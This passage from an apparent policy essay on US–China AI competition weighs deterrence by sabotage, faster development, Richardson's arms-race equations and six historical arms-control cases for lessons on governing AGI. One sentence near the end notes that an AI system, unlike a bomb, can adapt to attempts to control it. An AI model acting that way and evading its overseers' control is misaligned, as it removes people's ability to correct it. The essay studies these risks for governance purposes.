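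Neither government seems to hold that belief now. Mazarr writes that American officials assume the United States is ahead and can stay ahead, while most Chinese experts see a gradual contest. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly across fields, through many small steps, so that no single moment would justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think attitudes will change as officials grasp the stakes, and point out that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also warn that Russia, which has a weak AI industry, might choose war if it could neither steal the best models nor disrupt them.

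### Keeping the conflict limited

Sabotage is worthwhile only if its expected benefit exceeds the harm from retaliation. Suppose a rival's success would do a state 10 units of harm and sabotage has a 60 percent chance of preventing it. The expected benefit is 6, so sabotage is worthwhile if retaliation would do 4 units of harm but not if it would do 8. The leading state can therefore weaken MAIM by threatening a severe response. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the US government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

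Hendrycks and colleagues want states to start with minor, covert interference and move to open attacks only if the project continues. Each step would warn the other side and give it a chance to back down, but it could also start a war. If each act of sabotage had a 5 percent chance of starting a war, ten acts would carry a risk of about 40 percent. Mild sabotage is easier to keep limited, but it deters least because its *K* is small.

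A victim could also blame the wrong country, because advanced AI would make it easier to disguise who carried out an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say this does not matter for deterrence, since a state will hesitate to start a project that is likely to fail, whoever sabotages it. But identifying the attacker correctly is very important for keeping the conflict limited. If Russia sabotaged an American project and Washington blamed China, the mistake could start a war between two nuclear powers.

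Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Iran has no nuclear weapons, so that case cannot show that an attack on China or the United States would stay limited. Delaney points out that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct conflict, and open attacks on each other's data centres would break sharply with that restraint.

### Kreps's case for going faster

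Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI, when states expect a powerful technology but do not know how far along their rivals are or what those rivals would tolerate. Her historical example is 1945 to 1962, when Washington and Moscow misjudged each other in crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She proposes shortening this period by developing AGI faster, and having developers reveal enough about their tests and computing power for others to follow their progress. AGI could then help governments predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or new sanctions, so fewer crises would start from misunderstandings.

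Kreps and the supporters of MAIM agree that uncertainty can provoke an attack and that openness would help. But MAIM's supporters would use the threat of attack to slow a state close to superintelligence, while Kreps wants states to pass through the uncertain period quickly.

Her argument depends on how much going faster raises the risk in each year. If the chance of war is 2 percent a year, the total risk is about 18 percent over ten uncertain years and about 10 percent over five. But if going twice as fast raises the yearly chance to 5 percent, the risk over five years is about 23 percent. Miles Brundage, also writing for Perry World House, thinks competition raises the danger because companies cut corners. He reports that outside testing of new models now lasts days or weeks, whereas companies sometimes used to hold a model back for many months.

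Kreps assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so acceleration could remove many years of uncertainty. If AGI is only a few years away, acceleration can save little time. Her Cold War example also fits her argument poorly, because the crises came after the United States got the bomb in 1945. The example supports giving rivals better information about each other more than it supports a faster race. She accepts that a state that is open about its progress may fall behind one that hides it, so competition could easily produce the speed she wants without the openness.

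### Threats and agreements

The deterrence condition assumes that holding back is safe. If a rival keeps racing, holding back might be worth −3 instead of 0, and the threshold for *q* becomes (*G* + 3)/(*G* + *K*). With *G* at 3 and *K* at 9, it rises from 25 to 50 percent. With *K* at 1, even the certainty of sabotage would not deter. A state that threatens its rival's project while speeding up its own therefore weakens its threat. Delaney thinks a China worried enough to attack would probably also accept limits on its own AI, which would make it easier for the United States to back down.

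Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a route to such limits. They doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without a way to detect and stop violations, or that governments would hurry to set up inspections without a strong reason. They intend the standoff to last only some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify better. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect the threat of sabotage to help a state demand inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state would first need those inspections to know when to carry out its threat. MIRI would place the red line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, both of which outsiders can see.

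The threat of sabotage or attack can support an agreement by deterring violations, but it is a poor replacement for one. Without an agreed limit, a government has to guess what would provoke an attack. It also has a reason to hide its data centres, which would make a later agreement harder to verify.

Two RAND proposals aim to prevent war without relying on sabotage. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, while each watches the other closely, keeps up in AI and protects its society against AI accidents and misuse. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience over trying to win or slow the race. Mazarr accepts that promises alone would not overcome the two countries' distrust. A state would have the strongest reason to break its promise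 if it thought its rival was about to dominate it, so each would still need to be able to survive an attack.

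## What past races and agreements show

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began to describe the causes of war in equations while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. In the games described so far, each government looks for the best response to its rival, but in Richardson's equations governments react out of habit. He wrote that the equations describe what people would do "if they did not stop to think".

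### Richardson's equations

Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, explains the model and what later researchers made of it. Two countries have arms of *x* and *y*, which could stand for yearly military spending or the number of warships. These amounts change at the following rates:

*dx/dt* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

*dy/dt* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

- The reaction terms, *k* and *l*, measure how strongly each country responds to the other's arms.
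- The restraint terms, *a* and *b*, measure how strongly the cost of its own arms holds each country back.
- The grievance terms, *g* and *h*, measure hostility that does not depend on the other's arms. Goodwill makes them negative.

The two countries return to a steady level of arms after a disturbance if the product of the restraint terms, *ab*, is greater than the product of the reaction terms, *kl*. If *kl* is greater, a small increase by one country leads to ever larger increases by both.

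Suppose each country has a restraint of 0.5 and a grievance of 10, so *ab* is 0.25, and each starts by spending 50 a year.

| *k* | *l* | *kl* | What happens to spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | Both countries stay at 50 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 | The first country rises to about 157 and the second to about 114 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | Both grow without limit and reach about 308 after ten years |

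In the second row, only one country has become more fearful. The other responds more calmly, which prevents a runaway race, but it still ends up spending more than twice as much as before.

Adding a third country can destabilize a stable pair. If each country reacts to each of the other two with a strength of 0.3, its total reaction is 0.6, which exceeds its restraint of 0.5. Spending then grows without limit, although it would have stayed at 50 with any two of the countries alone.

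Goodwill creates a tipping point when reactions are strong. With both reactions at 0.6 and both grievances at −10, two countries will race if each spends slightly more than 100 and disarm if each spends slightly less. This resembles a trust dilemma, because the same two countries can end up either racing or disarming. Richardson thought the European powers were in balance in 1907 and 1908, and that a slightly weaker arms race might have prevented the First World War. Paul Diehl, a political scientist writing in the same book as Smith, doubts that historians would accept this.

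Governments also respond to each other with a delay, because they need time to gather intelligence, pass budgets and build factories. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, calculate the longest delay at which a stable balance stays stable. When the two countries are alike, the limit is π/(2(*a* + *k*)), which is about two years in the first row of the table. Beyond that, each country keeps responding to a situation that has already changed, and spending swings up and down by growing amounts. If the reactions and restraints were six times as strong, as they might be in a fast-moving technology, the limit would fall to about four months. Faria and Martynyuk conclude that peace is impossible beyond a certain delay even if both sides want it. This conclusion goes further than their equations, which describe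 arms but not the decision to fight.

Richardson's model also leaves out budgets, finish lines, agreements and any attempt to outwit the other side. In the model, governments arm partly because their rivals do, whereas the peace researcher Dieter Senghaas thought a country's armaments policy develops mostly independently of its rivals. Spending data can rarely show which view is right. Richardson took the rapid growth of military spending from 1908 to 1914 as support for his model, but generals and arms manufacturers could have produced the same growth without any foreign rival. Smith finds little statistical evidence that countries react to each other in stable ways. India and Pakistan fitted the model better than most from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

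AI may fit the model even less well. The economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator argued in 1999 that the model would not describe military technologies in which each advance makes the next more productive. AI that speeds up AI research might be such a technology. Rivals developing a technology of this kind could settle at either a high or a low level of arms, and an agreement could move them from one to the other.

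### Whether arms races lead to war

Richardson found that historians mentioned an arms race in connection with only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929. In 1979 Michael Wallace reported that 23 of 28 disputes between countries in an arms race had ended in war, compared with 3 of 71 other disputes. But other researchers could not replicate his study, and he had split each world war into several pairs of countries, so two wars supplied much of his evidence. In 1983 Diehl found that only a quarter of disputes that followed a build-up on both sides ended in war. About three quarters of the wars he studied had no such build-up beforehand.

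Even if disputes preceded by arms races reliably end in war more often, this would not prove that the races cause war, because hostility can cause both. In a hypothetical set of 200 disputes, half are between bitter rivals and half between milder ones. War follows 40 percent of the bitter disputes and 5 percent of the milder ones. Arms races precede 80 of the bitter disputes and 10 of the milder ones but have no effect on the outcome. About 36 percent of the disputes with an arms race would still end in war, compared with 11 percent of the others. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (1998), Crescenzi and Diehl therefore called for tests of whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious.

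Diehl reports a growing consensus that arms races are dangerous in some circumstances, but researchers still disagree about whether the races cause wars or are only a symptom of hostility. At least one study suggests that nuclear weapons may reduce the danger. Losing an arms race can also be dangerous. According to History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?*, events in the 1930s seemed to show that the Second World War happened because France, Britain and the United States failed to outgun Japan, Italy and Germany.

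### How often rivals limit their arms

In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 arms-control agreements since 1713, fewer than one a year. They are only somewhat more common than wars between states. Her count includes limits that victors imposed on defeated countries, such as those in the Treaty of Versailles, so voluntary agreements between equals are even rarer. The count does not give a success rate, because nobody knows how many workable agreements rivals failed to make.

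Coe and Vaynman link the rarity of arms control agreements to the trade-off between transparency and security. They find that this trade-off hindered agreements with Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and during the Cold War. Those arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The trade-off was therefore important, though other obstacles were present in the same periods.

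### Six cases

The table puts the same five questions to one race and five attempts at agreement.

| Case | What did the sides expect to gain? | Who had the resources? | Could outsiders see cheating? | Could governments control their own people? | What happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–45 | A bomb before the enemy had one | The United States, with British help | There was no agreement, and neither side could see the other's work | Mostly, but spies gave designs to Moscow | The United States outran a much smaller German effort |
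| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Safety for the United States, and equality for the Soviet Union | Only the United States had bombs | Not inside the Soviet Union | Largely | The talks failed and both sides kept building |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Lower spending without falling behind | Five naval powers | Yes, for large warships | Yes at first, but less so in Japan | The limits lasted until 1936 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Fewer nuclear states, and help with nuclear power | Five nuclear states and a few suppliers | Often at declared sites, rarely at secret ones | Mostly, but one engineer spread bomb technology | Nine states have nuclear weapons |
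| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | An end to germ weapons, or a secret advantage in them | Mainly the superpowers | Hardly at all | Yes, and Moscow used that control to cheat | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Protection from ultraviolet light | A few chemical companies | Mostly | Mostly, despite some illegal production | Countries ended nearly all production of the main chemicals |

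### The Manhattan Project

American and British leaders feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. The fear was reasonable, because chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938 and Germany had excellent physicists. But early in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, as Mark Walker documents in *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989). The United States went on to spend about $2 billion on its bomb project and employ more than 100,000 people at once, while Germany spent roughly a thousandth as much.

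The Allies learned how far behind Germany was only in late November 1944, when an American intelligence team found a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project once its original purpose no longer applied, but the others continued. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. By then the government had other uses for the bomb, including ending the war with Japan.

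American secrecy about the atomic bomb worked against Germany but not against the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed on so much information that the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was close to a copy of an American one, as David Holloway describes in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). Zaidi and Dafoe report in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet test still surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners.

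Some Americans now assume that China is racing towards superintelligence, on evidence about as weak as the Allies had that Germany was racing to build an atomic bomb. The main difference is that today's developers are private companies with their own reasons to continue. President Roosevelt could have closed the American bomb project with one order, since the government paid for it and no customer depended on it.

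### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium and every plant that could help make a bomb. As an early answer to the commitment problem, the authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no state would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

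Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal that June, made it harsher. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The plan would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would give up its bombs only later. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could stop partway through the process after giving up very little.

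The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. States would destroy all atomic bombs within three months, keep the veto and punish violators under their own laws. Each side asked the other to take the main risk first. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. Neither side paused its bomb programme during the talks. The number of atomic bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949, and nuclear arsenals passed 10,000 weapons by 1959.

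The plan might have failed even with a fairer timetable. Zaidi and Dafoe think any of several causes could have been enough to defeat it, including mistrust and clashes elsewhere in the world. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Even so, the United States had officially proposed giving up its monopoly on the bomb less than a year after first using it. Secretary of State James Byrnes had accepted the idea in late 1945, after finding that the bomb did not help him win concessions from Moscow. A frightening demonstration of AI could turn proposals that look naive today into official policy just as quickly.

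AI talks have a similar problem of timing, since the United States wants to keep its lead while China wants to catch up before accepting limits. But spreading facilities among countries would do less to preserve a balance in AI, because a state that seized a uranium plant would gain only that plant, while one that copied an AI model could run it in all its data centres.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

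US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the Washington conference in November 1921 by offering to scrap 30 large American warships, some of them still under construction. The resulting treaty fixed the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy, and stopped most new battleship construction for ten years. All five countries could save money without much change in their relative naval strength. Japan's navy was taking close to a third of its government's budget, and the US Congress did not want to pay for a fleet larger than Britain's.

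Japan asked for a higher ratio, but American codebreakers were reading its telegrams and knew it would settle for less. Hughes therefore avoided the problem Fearon describes of not knowing a rival's real limits.

The treaty included no inspections. Coe and Vaynman explain that shipyards took years to build a battleship and usually worked in the open, so spies and newspapers would report any serious violation in time for others to respond. A navy could hide that a ship was slightly over the weight limit, but the extra weight added little military strength.

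The same powers failed to limit their armies and air forces. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could quickly call up trained men. Checking such limits would have required inspectors. France would not trust Germany without them, but Britain feared that they would expose its military weaknesses.

Even the naval limits restrained only part of the race. The 1922 treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, so navies competed in those until a 1930 treaty restricted them too. Many Japanese officers resented both agreements. A nationalist shot Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi a few months after his government accepted the 1930 treaty. Japan left the system at the end of 1936 after giving two years' notice, so the other powers knew the limits were ending.

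The largest AI data centres are like battleships in being expensive, slow to build and hard to hide. But unlike battleships, they also have civilian uses, as did the airliner factories that made limits on air power so difficult.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return they may receive civilian nuclear technology. The five states that tested a bomb before 1967 may keep their nuclear weapons but promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

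The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) argues that Cold War arms control was partly a joint effort by the superpowers to contain challenges to their dominance. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is therefore a better precedent for the United States and China limiting what others do with AI than for the two countries limiting each other.

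IAEA inspectors compare a state's records with measurements of its nuclear material, and use seals and cameras to check that nobody has moved it between visits. They treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and aim to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month.

Inspecting declared sites does not reveal material that a state never declared. Iraq ran a secret bomb programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and they discovered how large it was only after the 1991 Gulf War. Coe and Vaynman report that parts of it stayed hidden even then, along with most of Iraq's biological weapons programme, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. In 1997 the IAEA responded with an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access in the states that accept it.

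Governments also failed to control some of their experts. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch contractor, took designs for uranium centrifuges to Pakistan. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them now. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty only partly explains why the number stayed low. Many states never wanted a bomb, and the United States protected allies such as South Korea while pressing them to abandon their programmes.

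Advanced chips resemble enriched uranium because only a few suppliers can make them. Unlike uranium, however, the same chips can do more each year as algorithms improve.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

President Nixon ended the American germ-weapons programme in November 1969. His advisers saw little military need for such weapons when the country already had nuclear ones, and feared that cheap germ weapons would help weaker states. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then supported a treaty that banned the weapons but allowed research for medicine and defence. The treaty did not provide for inspections, and the same laboratory equipment can be used for weapons or for permitted research.

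The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make vaccines and other civilian products. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas reconstruct the programme's history from interviews and documents in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). The programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet Western governments learned its scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Some Soviet scientists believed that the United States was also secretly developing biological weapons.

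In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Matthew Meselson and colleagues disproved this in 1994 by showing that most of the victims lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. The accident harmed the Soviet Union itself, but its biological weapons programme continued for more than a decade.

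That record suggests that an AI accident may not be enough to stop a race, at least where a government can hide the cause. A dangerous AI project, like a germ laboratory, can harm its own developer first. But training a leading AI model is harder to hide, because it still takes enough chips and electricity for others to notice, while a germ laboratory can look like an ordinary vaccine plant.

Governments later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors could expose defence work and trade secrets without reliably catching cheats.

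### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported severe ozone losses over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to cut production of the main CFCs by half, and later amendments ended nearly all production.

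The United States had good reason to cut CFCs even if nobody else did. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites official estimates that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Acting alone would still have brought benefits of about $1.4 trillion. This was close to the harmony game described earlier. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, also expected to sell substitutes.

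Because governments could benefit from the Montreal Protocol without joining, its members banned trade in CFCs with non-members. Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that such penalties can make joining worthwhile once enough others have joined. If a country saves 6 by staying out but loses 1 for each member that refuses to trade with it, it is 3 better off outside when there are three members but 3 worse off when there are nine. Developing countries also had ten extra years to comply and received help paying for substitutes from a fund that has approved more than $4 billion. Every member of the United Nations has now joined.

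Scientists can check compliance by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising since about 2012. Using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers. The Chinese government had probably not ordered the violation, so other governments could treat it as a failure of enforcement rather than a broken promise.

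An uncontrolled AI system could harm every country, as ozone loss did. But nobody expected to dominate the world by making more CFCs, and companies could replace them at a reasonable cost. A government that gave up AGI would have no substitute that offered the same military power.

### Conditions that recur

Under the Washington Naval Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, outsiders could detect large violations without learning many secrets. This was not possible under the Biological Weapons Convention, and in 1946 the Soviet Union would not accept the access needed to verify international control of atomic energy. Verification under the Non-Proliferation Treaty has worked better at declared sites than at secret ones. Being able to see violations gives other states time to respond, but it does not keep a dissatisfied state in an agreement, as Japan's departure from the Washington treaty showed.

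The reward for cheating was also smaller in the successful cases. One extra battleship or a hidden CFC factory would not have let a state dominate its rivals. The expected reward was much larger for the bomb in 1946, and it would be for AGI too if a government expected a decisive advantage from it.

Under the successful agreements, the strongest members lost little ground to each other while they carried out the terms. Battleship ratios stayed close to what the navies already had or could afford, and the non-proliferation bargain let the superpowers keep their nuclear weapons. By contrast, the 1946 plans for international control of atomic energy would have required one side to take a large risk before the other. Payments, technology and trade penalties then brought in weaker states, but these would do less to restrain a leading power.

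Strong control at home did not make a government's promises reliable. The Soviet government controlled its scientists closely enough to hide a huge violation for 17 years, until one of them escaped abroad. Dutch security failed to stop Khan, but the Dutch government was not trying to break its treaty commitments.

The commitment and transparency problems fit these patterns better than trust or mistrust alone. The naval powers distrusted each other but could see each other's battleships, while the signatories of the Biological Weapons Convention relied on promises that nobody could check.

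Six cases cannot show how much each condition matters. Even if each of the five questions had only a yes or no answer, there would be 32 combinations, and six cases can cover at most six. Four of the cases involve the same two superpowers or the years just before their rivalry, so they are not independent tests. The six cases are also famous and were chosen for their lessons, so a random sample of races might look different.

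Whether an agreement looks successful depends on when it is judged. A historian writing in 1930 would have called the Washington Naval Treaty a success, while one writing in 1942 might have called it a failure. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the Baruch Plan as a single observation because one large shock could have changed the result. They also have fewer Soviet than American sources. They recommend studying how officials formed beliefs and made decisions rather than relying on the outcome.

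A single case can still show that something is possible. The Washington treaty shows that rivals can agree to limit a major weapon, and that an agreement can work without inspectors. The Soviet germ programme shows that a state can hide a project with tens of thousands of workers. Neither case shows how likely the United States and China would be to keep an agreement on AI.

### Where the nuclear analogy fails

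Half of the six cases and many of the proposals for governing AI come from nuclear history. Zaidi and Dafoe consider it a useful comparison but list several differences. One is that once a country can be sure of retaliating after a nuclear attack, it gains little from more bombs, so two rivals can accept equal limits. AI has no obvious point beyond which improvements add little, so a state with very good AI may still fear a rival whose AI is better.

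Early nuclear technology had few commercial uses, so governments could restrict uranium without disrupting much of the economy. AI already earns companies large revenues, and limiting it would affect office workers and hospitals as well as armies. AI accidents are also harder to foresee, because an AI system, unlike a bomb, can adapt to attempts to control it.

Some of the differences between AI and nuclear technology have narrowed since Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021. They described AI as more open and international, but leading American companies now keep their best models and methods private. They also expected private companies to push the science forward whatever governments did. Companies still face commercial pressure to do so, but governments can interrupt them, as the US government did in June 2026 when it forced Anthropic to suspend two models within hours.

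A few differences from 1946 favour agreement on AI. Zaidi and Dafoe think today's great powers know more about each other than Washington and Moscow did then, and that their interests conflict less completely. American and Chinese researchers read each other's papers, and their countries' economies depend on trade with each other. The chip controls and travel limits described earlier are weakening some of these links.

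The diplomats of 1946 also had clear evidence of the danger. They had just lived through a world war and seen what two bombs did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and they still failed to agree. The break-in at Hugging Face was a real AI accident, but it did far less harm. Governments that want to limit AGI before a disaster would have to act on forecasts and test results, as they did with ozone, while giving up a technology they value far more than CFCs.
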